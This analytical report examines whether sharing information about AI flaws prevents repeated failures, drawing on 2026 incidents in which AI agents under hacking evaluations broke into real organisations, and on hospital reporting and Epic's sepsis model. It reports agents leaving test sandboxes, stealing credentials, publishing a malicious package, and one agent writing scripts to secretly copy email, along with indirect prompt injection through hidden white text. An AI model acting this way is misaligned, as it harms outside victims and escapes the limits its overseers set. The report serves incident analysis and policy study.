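The transfer rates of 44% to 81% apply only to attacks that had already succeeded, so they don't measure the share of all flaws that competing models have in common. Participants in the second competition could also see the agent's whole conversation, unlike a clinic that hides white text in a letter. The competitions used simulated settings, and developers have since replaced many of the models tested in 2025.

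### When are two AI flaws the same?

A transferred attack shows that someone working on a second model could succeed with the same attack, but not that anyone would think of it independently. To measure rediscovery, the organisers would need to know how many participants came up with the same attack on their own, and have a rule for deciding when two attacks are the same.

Developers of ordinary software can treat two reports as the same flaw if one correction to the code fixes both, which they find out by making the correction. AI flaws often have no such correction. Suppose one person gets the note-taker to follow an instruction in white type and another does it with an ordinary sentence in black type. These could count as two flaws, because stripping out invisible text stops only the first attack. They could also count as one, because both attacks work for the same reason, which is that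 the model treats a letter as a source of commands.

The rediscovery rate depends heavily on what counts as the same flaw. If every wording is a separate flaw, the 2025 competition produced tens of thousands of flaws and few exact duplicates. If every indirect prompt injection is the same flaw, participants rediscovered it thousands of times. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* uses a definition between these two, with software grouping attacks that have very similar text. The groups show that some attack templates work across several models and tasks. But one participant might have reused a template many times, or others might have copied it, so the size of a group doesn't show how many people thought of the template independently.

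In practice, two AI flaws could be treated as the same if the same safeguard stops both. Capture–recapture could then give a rough estimate of how many flaws two test teams had both missed. The estimate would change whenever someone invented a better safeguard, but the rule would fit what a hospital needs to know, which is whether its existing safeguards will work.

### Duplicate reports from automated tools

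AI tools also search ordinary software for bugs, and people who run similar tools on the same code will tend to report the same ones. These bugs are separate from flaws in AI systems. If fifty people use an AI model to find the same memory error in a web browser, we still can't tell how many hospitals will discover that their AI note-taker follows instructions hidden in white text. One product can have both kinds of flaw, though, since the code that imports letters into the note-taker is ordinary software and may contain ordinary bugs.

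Automated tools can distort the count. Google's ClusterFuzz, an older kind of tool, feeds junk data to Chrome, looks for crashes and files bug reports automatically. In the first version of their study, Herr and colleagues mistakenly counted some flaws as rediscovered when ClusterFuzz had reported them twice. After they removed these and added newly available records, Chrome's rediscovery rate fell by about three percentage points.

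The researchers still counted a flaw as rediscovered if both ClusterFuzz and an outsider had found it, even when the outsider used the same kind of tool. This makes sense for judging how soon an attacker might find the flaw, because attackers can use the tool too, but it doesn't work for capture–recapture. Suppose two people run the same AI tool on the same program, each finds 40 bugs, and 38 bugs are common to both. The formula puts the total at 40 × 40/38, or about 42, so almost nothing seems left to find. But the program could have hundreds of other bugs that this tool always misses.

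A rise in duplicate reports could mean that more people are searching, or that more of them are using the same tool. To tell these apart, a bug bounty platform would have to record which tool each person used as well as when the report arrived. The distinction matters less to a company deciding whether to keep a bug quiet, because secrecy gains very little time if anybody with a common tool can find the bug in an afternoon.

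### Testing whether sharing prevents repeated failures

None of these rates measures how much repeated work or harm secrecy causes. Transfer shows only that a warning about one model could be relevant to users of another. To find out whether warnings help, researchers would need to compare organisations that share vulnerability data with similar ones that don't.

A study by Arora and colleagues, which Ozment summarises, compares flaws in ordinary software that finders published immediately with flaws that they first reported only to the vendor. Immediate publication made vendors more likely to release a patch, and to release it sooner, but it also led to more attacks. The study did not test a confidential warning to other hospitals, which might bring some of the benefit with fewer attacks.

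Comparing hospitals that belong to an exchange with hospitals that don't would be misleading. Hospitals with good security staff are more likely to join, and would probably have fewer repeat incidents anyway. They are also more likely to notice their incidents, so membership could even appear to cause failures. A fairer test would let hospitals join in a random order and compare those already receiving warnings with those still waiting. Researchers could send the same harmless test letters to both groups, so the result wouldn't depend on how well each hospital monitors its own system.

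Even then, the study could miss the benefit of sharing. If a hospital in the exchange reports the white type and the supplier fixes the product for everyone, the hospitals still waiting benefit as much as the members, and the researchers would find no difference between the groups. To detect the benefit, they would need to record when the supplier learned of each flaw and from whom, or randomise whole groups of hospitals that use different products.

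The study would also have to be large. Suppose 20% of hospitals without warnings have a repeat incident in a year, and warnings halve that to 10%. With 50 hospitals in each group, researchers would expect ten incidents without warnings and five with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need about 200 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They might need fewer if they also measured the hours staff spend investigating flaws that another hospital has already explained.

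## What AI companies disclosed about their incidents, and when

Nobody has run a trial like that for AI warnings, but events in 2026 allow a rough check. Several AI developers had similar incidents within a few months, and they published enough dates to work out, in some cases, whether anybody knew about one incident early enough to prevent the next.

In these incidents, AI agents under test reached the real systems of outside organisations. Before releasing a new model, developers test how well it can hack, often with some of its safeguards switched off. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to break into a made-up company's network and find a hidden piece of text.

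### The incidents and their dates

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face did not know at the time which model the agent ran on. The model turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents looking for the answers to a security test ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company traced the breach to its agents the next day. It disclosed this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

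That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own logs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. Claude models had broken into three organisations, the first in April. In the most serious incident, they took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

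The table lists these incidents with the other main cases. An asterisk marks tests run by Irregular, a security company that AI developers hire to test their models.

| Whose agents, and who was affected | Event | Detected | Victim told | Public | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI; Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face), 19 July (OpenAI) | By 21 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
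| Anthropic; three organisations* | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI; a website* | Probably May | By 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August | OpenAI |
| Meta; one company* | Probably May | By late July | Unclear | 5 August | Meta |
| Google; three companies* | May | By late July | Unclear | 18 September | Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, in a UK government test; people and online platforms | From 25 July | 28 July | By late August | By 4 August | The UK testers |
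| OpenAI; an Australian government server | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By 30 September | Unclear |
| Trajectory Labs; Epoch AI | 20 October | Epoch AI noticed | Already knew | By 16 November | Both organisations |
| A security researcher; WorkOS | 25 October | 30 October | Already knew | November | Apparently WorkOS |

Some of the incident dates are uncertain. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) notes that Meta did not disclose when its test took place. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the incidents at all four of Irregular's clients to May, but Anthropic dates its earliest to April.

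The Australian case is the least well documented. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reported that Australia was conducting a forensic investigation after an agent accessed non-public files and wrote other files to an internal government server. Without firm dates for the event and its detection, it is unclear who knew what, and when.

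The two October cases came from tests by a research company and a security researcher, not by large AI developers. The research company, Trajectory Labs, was studying how agents behave when given an impossible task. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that about 40 of its agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, another research organisation. In the other case, an AI hacking tool took customers' names, phone numbers and details of sales conversations from WorkOS, an American technology company. According to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), the security researcher who had been testing the tool came forward, called it an accident and said he had deleted the data.

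Anthropic took far longer to notice its incidents than to disclose them. The earliest went unnoticed for at least twelve weeks, and Anthropic disclosed it publicly six days after finding it. Google's case went unnoticed for at least about eight weeks, and then was not reported in the news for another seven. The formula for the fifty hospitals treats the two delays alike, but protecting companies that share data would shorten only the delay after detection.

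### One testing firm and four developers

All three of Anthropic's incidents happened in Irregular's test environment or while Claude was interacting with it. The environment had a live internet connection, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told Claude there was no internet access, so Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

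OpenAI (2026) described much the same incident in a statement on 4 August. One of its models attacked a real site after Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched the site's domain. Google's model made the same mistake, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*).

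The incidents had a common cause, but they were not all the same incident. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario in which models from several developers attacked the same real domain. If so, competing developers' models broke into the same company. But Anthropic describes three different scenarios, and only one involved the matching name. The other two, the malicious package and the attack on a third company, shared its open internet connection. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The difference matters to the victims, although a single correction by Irregular could stop all of the attacks.

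Anthropic privately notified Irregular on Monday 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI on Wednesday. According to OpenAI, Irregular had also communicated about related incidents at other developers. Irregular says it told all the relevant developers in late July, and that it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's public disclosure on 30 July. Competitors who might never have contacted each other heard about the same fault within days because they shared a supplier that could check the logs for all of them.

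Irregular told the public much less. On 7 August it declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Later that month it published its own account, which it said it had timed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet commented. Readers who trusted that statement would have concluded that only three developers were involved, but Irregular later said it had told a fourth in July.

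### Did anyone know in time?

Withholding information about an incident can cause a repeat only if somebody knew about the first incident before the second happened. Somebody did in four of the five pairs below, but in two of those four the first incident was already public by then. Secrecy between companies is rarely the best explanation for the repetition.

| Earlier incident | Who knew in time | Later incident | Why no warning prevented it |
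|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Nobody | Google, May | Nobody had spotted it in the logs |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet, late May | A team at OpenAI | Hugging Face, 11 July | The people handling the response didn't grasp its significance |
| Hugging Face, with OpenAI's role made public on 21 July | The public | UK government test, 25 July | The testers allowed internet access on purpose |
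| Anthropic's three incidents, found 24 July | Anthropic | UK government test, 25 July | There was one day to pass it on |
| The summer's incidents | The public | Epoch AI and WorkOS, October | Publicity was not enough |

Anthropic and Google, two competitors, had the same kind of incident a few weeks apart, which is the closest of these cases to the usual idea of rediscovery. Late detection and a common cause explain the repetition, and secrecy played no part. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July. Irregular adds that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, in logs that are full of hacking because hacking is the task. The same explanation applies to the OpenAI and Meta tests if they also took place in May.

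Anthropic had the transcripts all along and needed only a day to find the incidents once it knew what to look for. In terms of the four-link claim, it had the data but did not yet know about the incidents, and a duty to share what a company knows would not have made anyone look for them.

In late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI saw agents breaking the rules by exchanging messages and reaching the internet. By 8 July the company had told JFrog, the maker of the software involved, about one vulnerability that the agents had exploited. OpenAI quickly reported what it recognised as an ordinary software flaw, but it had not yet understood what the agents' behaviour meant for its tests, which then resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on the signs.

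If OpenAI had announced in early June that its agents were getting out of sealed tests, Anthropic might have found its April incident about seven weeks sooner, since it found its incidents three days after the real announcement. An earlier announcement might have prevented any Irregular incidents that happened in June or July, but it is unclear how many did because Anthropic gives a date only for the earliest. It would have come too late to prevent Google's, which happened in May.

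The UK test is a better candidate for a missed warning. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, began it on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had halted its own security tests on 23 July and knew by 24 July that Claude had attacked real organisations. Anthropic says it notified Irregular and the three victims on 27 July, but doesn't mention AISI. According to Martin, the UK test included one of the models behind Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5, which sent phishing e-mails to real software developers.

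A call from Anthropic on that Friday might have led AISI to postpone the test. It might also have changed nothing, because Anthropic's problem was an internet connection that should have been closed, while AISI had deliberately opened its connection to make the test realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes such permissive conditions as part of how AISI tests. The more general lesson, that agents will target real outsiders to pass a test, was already public. AISI detected unusual data transfers on the fourth day of the test and contained the activity within about an hour, whereas the Irregular incidents had gone unnoticed for months. The news from OpenAI could have made AISI watch more closely, but no source shows that it did.

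By October, the risk had been public for about three months. OpenAI had also reported in August that its agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and that this had contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Trajectory Labs gave its agents an impossible task and told them never to stop. It wanted to study this behaviour, so it probably knew about the risk. The company had first-hand knowledge of the earlier failure when it later moved the experiment to a local copy of Epoch AI's website, but some agents still found their way back to the real one.

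AIUC's founders opened their SC Media column on the harm of keeping incidents secret with the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents. These are much better evidence that disclosure helps with detection than that secrecy does harm, since Anthropic's earliest incident came before OpenAI's, neither company had understood what was happening, and the causes were different. OpenAI's announcement led a competitor to uncover a different fault, which led to the discovery of incidents at three more tests. A warning can evidently help a recipient that doesn't have the same flaw, a possibility the ten-firm game left out.

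### Google's seven weeks of silence

Google withheld its incident from the public until The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Irregular had told the company in late July that one of its Gemini models had broken into three real companies. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google thought the events did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no damage and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. The company compared this to a bug bounty. That comparison is generous, because firms that offer bug bounties invite outsiders to test their systems, and these three had not invited Gemini.

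There is little evidence that anyone suffered a repeat incident because of this silence. Irregular had already fixed its environment, and Anthropic had published a detailed account of the same fault. Google says it informed the three companies and the authorities, but does not say when. But when the White House invited Google and other developers in early August to discuss voluntary rules for security tests, the public knew of only three of the four developers with incidents at Irregular.

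The episode fits poorly with the idea that reputational harm falls as more companies report. Three competitors had disclosed by 5 August, so a fourth announcement should have done little reputational harm, and silence should have looked worse if anyone found out. Google still stayed silent, perhaps because it expected nobody to find out or because it thought the matter trivial. Disclosure had also caused trouble for companies that went first. Pardesi and Dey reported that a group of state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face breach.

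None of the companies publicly cited trade secrets as a reason for withholding information. Google cited the lack of damage, Irregular cited its continuing investigation and respect for its customers' own processes, and Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the victims. The companies may have had other, undisclosed reasons. State law may not have required disclosure. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) write that it arguably did not require OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face breach.

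### When developers warn their competitors

AI developers have sometimes warned competitors voluntarily. In 2024 Anthropic briefed other developers about a jailbreak that relied on very long prompts before it published the technique. The same year, Microsoft notified other vendors about a jailbreak that also worked on their models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results.

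These examples rule out the strongest version of the claim, that developers never tell rivals about flaws. They also fit the economics quite well, because the developers had little to lose by sharing. The jailbreaks were research findings, so announcing them brought some credit, and no outsider had been injured. Because the attacks worked on several companies' models, the warning was useful to many recipients and didn't single out the sender as careless. An incident with real victims is a harder test, because the company has to admit that its own agents did the damage.

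Some developers did better on this harder test in 2026 than the models would predict. Within a week, Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims it contacted had not noticed, and it urged other developers to check their own records. It could probably have stayed silent for some time. OpenAI published a long technical report in August, but Hugging Face had already exposed the breach.

In November OpenAI also disclosed a near miss. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that one of OpenAI's agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. No journalist or victim would have found this. OpenAI said the cause might be that training models to resist prompt injection had backfired, but that it was unsure. A competitor that trains its models similarly could check for the same behaviour.

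### What the companies' accounts leave out

Case reports cover only the incidents that became known. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, Anthropic searched its logs, and a newspaper heard about Google's incident. These accounts would omit any incident that the victim missed, the developer never looked for and no journalist heard about. CNA reported in November that AI companies had often disclosed such events weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Even a thorough search can miss incidents. Six weeks after Anthropic published its review, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that the company had found a fourth case.

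This selection probably makes companies look more open than they are, because it leaves out those that successfully hid their incidents. It could also exaggerate the role of late detection, because companies that noticed an incident early and kept quiet would not appear in the table.

The companies also write most of the accounts, and they choose what to count. Irregular's account has no total number of incidents, only phrases like "a handful". Woodward told The Record that nothing in it was "falsifiable by an outside reader". The same article contrasts Irregular's account with AISI's technical report, which includes the names of the models, the number of incidents and the times of detection. Google has not named the victims or the version of Gemini, so outsiders cannot easily check its statement that the model stopped each time.

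Outside reviewers help with disclosure. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents and published their own report. Companies also correct themselves. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several changes to the published accounts and argues that dated corrections are a sign of reporting that works, as long as they are made openly.

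The biggest obstacle to testing the rediscovery claim is that neither OpenAI nor Meta has published the date of its test. Anthropic found its incidents on Friday 24 July and told Irregular on Monday. If another developer's model attacked a real company through the same open connection that weekend, an immediate call to Irregular would have prevented the attack. This is unlikely, because press reports place the OpenAI and Meta tests in May.

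## What hospital records and evaluations show

Anthropic found its incidents within a day because it held all the logs itself. Nobody can search hospital records that way. When an AI tool fails in a US hospital, ward staff have to report the failure to the safety department, which may then tell the supplier, other hospitals and a regulator. The reporting can stop at any of these steps.

| Step | Who knows about the failure | Why it may go no further |
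|---|---|---|
| Staff report | A doctor or nurse | They correct the note and carry on with their shift |
| Internal review | The safety department | The reviewer files it as a drug error and never asks about the software |
| Supplier | A support desk | The contract limits what the hospital may tell other customers |
| Privacy check | The hospital's privacy office | The letter and the note identify a patient |
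| Regulator | Possibly nobody | The product may not count as a medical device |

### What staff report

Hospitals fail to record much of the harm that happens in them, whether or not AI is involved. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department reported that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In a 2025 report, the same office found that hospitals had captured half of such events, though the improvement may partly be due to counting more of the ways hospitals track harm. Events were often missed because staff did not think of them as harm or because the hospital did not normally record events of that kind.

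In a study published in 2007, Sari and colleagues found something similar when they compared incident reports at one large NHS hospital in England with patients' case notes. Of the 324 incidents they found, 270 appeared only in the case notes. The reporting system had picked up 5% of the incidents that harmed patients.

Reviewers could find this unreported harm because the case notes described it. An AI note-taker that leaves out a drug reaction damages the record reviewers would use. If the patient then gets the wrong drug, the hospital may record the resulting reaction accurately without knowing that software played a part.

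### Contracts that silence the customer

If the safety department suspects the software, it will probably call the supplier, but the contract may limit whom else it can tell. In the Journal of the American Medical Association in 2009, Ross Koppel of the University of Pennsylvania and the software designer David Kreda described two common clauses. A hold-harmless clause makes the hospital and its staff responsible for harm the software causes, on the reasoning that trained clinicians should notice its mistakes. A non-disclosure clause stops the hospital from talking about those mistakes. According to Penn Medicine, Koppel said most health software contracts barred hospitals from openly disclosing problems, even to other customers using the same product.

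Koppel and Kreda's examples included software that confused kilograms with pounds when working out doses, and software that wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies. A doctor can hardly be expected to notice that a warning is missing if she has never seen it. The allergy example is very close to the invented note-taker.

The two clauses make each other worse. Under the first, the hospital pays if a patient sues, so any written warning it sends is evidence in a case it would have to pay for. The supplier has less reason to investigate because the failure costs it little. Even if the hospital is willing to send a warning, the second clause forbids it.

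A task force of the American Medical Informatics Association later called hold-harmless clauses unethical, as CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011) reported. The task force's report, Goodman, Berner and colleagues' *Challenges in ethics, safety, best practices, and oversight regarding HIT vendors*, had authors from two vendors, GE Healthcare and Siemens, so the objection did not come only from customers.

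In 2015 journalists used public records requests to obtain 11 contracts from hospitals and health systems in New York City, California and Florida. The contracts covered six of the biggest suppliers of digital records systems, and all but one of the contracts had a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public. The sample is small, and the contracts don't show whether any of these hospitals wanted to speak. But they are written evidence, whereas most of the evidence about withholding is self-reported.

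### What the federal gag-clause rule leaves out

In 2020 ONC, the federal office that runs health software certification, banned many of these restrictions. ONC's *Communications Condition of Certification Fact Sheet* (2022) says the ban targets "gag clauses" in suppliers' contracts. Suppliers must comply with the ban to have their software certified. Nearly every large supplier of hospital records software needs certification, because hospitals that use uncertified systems can lose Medicare money.

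eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, as in force in August 2026, covers six subjects, including the security and usability of certified software and users' experiences with it. If a hospital's note-taker is part of such software, how much protection the hospital gets for discussing these subjects depends on whom it tells.

| What the hospital wants to pass on | To a government agency, accreditor or patient safety organisation, as a report of a hazard | To another hospital |
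|---|---|---|
| The draft note left out a drug reaction | The supplier can't restrict it | The supplier generally can't restrict it |
| A screenshot of the draft note | The supplier can't restrict it | The supplier can limit the number of screenshots and forbid changes other than notes and resizing |
| How the supplier's filter works behind the screen | The supplier can't restrict it | The supplier can forbid it |
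| A fault found while testing the product for the supplier before release | The supplier can't restrict it | The supplier can forbid it until the product is on sale |

Suppliers may also restrict messages that reveal their intellectual property, but only as far as needed to protect it. The hospital should still be free to tell others that the note-taker follows instructions written in white text in imported letters, and that switching off letter imports helps. For certified software, the contract is therefore no longer a good reason to withhold these details, which are the most useful part of a warning.

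The rule has several gaps. It does not bind a start-up that sells a separate AI note-taker and never seeks certification. It does nothing about hold-harmless clauses or patients' lawsuits, and it allows hospitals to speak but does not require them to. Old clauses can also stay in a contract until the parties next change or renew it, although the supplier must not enforce them and must send customers a yearly notice saying so. ModMed makes this promise in its *Communication Condition of Certification Notice*. A hospital manager who reads only the contract could still believe she has to keep quiet.

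ONC is reducing what suppliers have to tell hospitals. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that suppliers of certified software had to provide an AI model card, which gives detailed information about the predictive tools they included. A rule ONC published on 28 October 2026 removes this duty from 28 December, along with the requirement to manage the tools' risks, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reported that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the model cards.

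ONC's reasoning drew on suppliers' reports that most clinical users paid little attention to this information. Model cards matter most to the analysts who decide whether to buy a tool or how to test it, even if nurses in the middle of a shift plausibly pay them little attention. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the removed requirements will depend on contracts instead and advises hospitals to review theirs. A large hospital group may well get a model card by asking for one in the contract, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

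### Confidential reports and who can learn from them

Hospitals can report errors and near misses to patient safety organisations (PSOs), and a patient's lawyer can't easily obtain those reports. Congress created PSOs in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. They look for patterns in the reports and advise hospitals on prevention. A hospital can choose whether to work with a PSO, and which one.

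Under the Act, the report that a hospital prepares for its PSO and the PSO's analysis of it are "patient safety work product". Courts generally can't order the hospital or the PSO to hand it over, and a patient can't use it as evidence. The medical record isn't protected, so the patient's lawyer can still see the faulty note. Unlike the privilege that breach lawyers use, this one is meant to let information leave the organisation.

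The protection also restricts who may see the material. The hospital's staff and the PSO can use it, and the Act allows some other disclosures, such as a report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a product the agency regulates. Other hospitals can normally see the material only if everyone identified in it agrees, or after someone has removed the details that identify patients, staff and hospitals. Anyone who knowingly discloses identifiable material without permission risks a fine.

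In the terms of the ten-firm game, the Act reduces what a hospital loses by sending a report, but other hospitals benefit only if the PSO turns the report into a warning. That may be difficult when the report is about AI. If three hospitals are trying out a new release of the note-taker, a warning that names the release and the month nearly identifies the hospital that sent the report. If the PSO removes those details, the warning might be only "check AI-drafted notes for omissions", which doesn't help an IT department. Hospitals also use different PSOs, so the hospital in the next town might not get the warning.

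A hospital can get around this by writing a second, separate warning based on the medical record and its own logs. It can send this warning to anyone, subject to privacy law and its contract, but the warning isn't privileged, so a cautious lawyer will probably advise sending only the first.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and hospital group, recommended this kind of confidential reporting in September 2025. Their guidance on the responsible use of AI encourages hospitals to report AI safety events, with identifying details removed, through bodies such as PSOs. The aim is to let hospitals learn from each other without new regulation.

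The guidance is voluntary, so hospitals may not follow it. Counting the hospitals that adopt it wouldn't show much, because a hospital can write a reporting policy and never file a report. It would be better to count the AI events that hospitals report to PSOs, and then the other hospitals that change something after a warning. The guidance also relies on staff to report events, and according to the inspector general, staff miss half of the harm.

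### Device reports at the FDA

Some medical device failures do reach a public database, the FDA's MAUDE, which contains reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers have to report all three when they learn of them. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but they don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody.

The hospital's near miss would therefore probably not appear in MAUDE. Software that only drafts notes generally isn't a medical device, so even a patient's death might not lead to a report.

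Even reports that reach the right agency may not contain enough detail to show whether AI contributed to a problem. In a 2024 study, Handley and colleagues examined 429 MAUDE reports on devices that use AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) didn't include enough information to tell.

MAUDE can't provide a rate of AI failures because it doesn't record how often people used each device. A manufacturer that reports conscientiously will also look worse than one that doesn't. MAUDE is better suited to finding individual cases, provided the person who filed the report wrote down what the software did.

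### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of hospitals testing the same AI tool involves a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, which sells records software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on.

A common measure of such a model is the area under the curve, or AUC. If you pick one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the AUC is the probability that the model gives the first a higher score. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its internal documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive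 power* noted that Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's patients and published the results in 2021. The data covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert level that Epic recommended, it flagged 6,971 stays, and about one in eight of those involved sepsis. It caught 843 of the sepsis cases (33%) and missed 1,709. The hospital's doctors had already caught many of those 843, and the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

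Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure seems to come from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis, but it had answered a question that was less useful to a doctor.

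The model also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model was partly relying on the doctor's own judgment. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that another Michigan team, in a 2024 study, suspected that the data behind the model's scores reflected doctors' suspicions in this way.

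Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 227,091 encounters at four US health systems.

| Test | Version | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | 1 | 0.76–0.83 | |
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 0.63 | 12% |
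| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |

The last two rows use an alert level that catches 60% of sepsis cases, so their alerts aren't directly comparable with Michigan's. The second version did better at every site, but 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged at that level, depending on the site, did not develop sepsis.

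The model's poor accuracy is a performance failure, not a security vulnerability, because nobody can exploit it to attack a hospital. It could count as a flaw under the broad definition if a hospital's safety policy requires reliable alerts, but security channels such as CERT would have no use for it.

### Which tests did hospitals need to repeat?

Hospitals kept testing the first version after Michigan's results were public. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments during 2023. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of them, and 2,253 of those patients had sepsis. It raised no alert for another 3,180 patients with sepsis. Within a six-hour window, it caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases.

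The Michigan researchers had already published their findings, so Ostermayer and colleagues repeated the work but did not rediscover the problem. They could not have learned how the model performs in a county emergency department from a study of a university hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 encounters, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Published AUCs for the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

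The second version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four health systems had to set the alert level at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's level could miss far more cases than it expected if the level was too high for its patients, or overwhelm its nurses with alerts if it was too low. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available. Following that advice excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, compared with 10% at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

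Patients differ even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* describes a hospital where 95% of the clinical measurements studied were associated with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% in intensive care. Lactate was the only measurement associated with sepsis in all nine services. The cohort, BIAlert, comes from Spain, so this variation is not limited to American hospitals or to Epic.

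But other parts of the work don't depend on local patients. Once one team has found that the model uses antibiotic orders as a warning sign, nobody else needs to rediscover it. The same goes for Epic's use of billing codes. The definition of sepsis is also worth agreeing on in advance. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a locally trained model's accuracy and how early it gave warning both varied substantially with the definition.

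As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose a proper test takes 400 hours of staff time, with 300 spent choosing a definition, writing the code and checking it, and 100 spent running it and setting the alert level. If 200 organisations each do everything themselves, they spend 80,000 hours. If one publishes its code and the others use it, the total falls by about three-quarters, to 20,300 hours, and every organisation still tests the model on its own patients.

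In practice the saving could be smaller, because health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally, according to Wong and colleagues. Published results can't save those systems any work, but they could still prevent harm by prompting them to check the tools they use.

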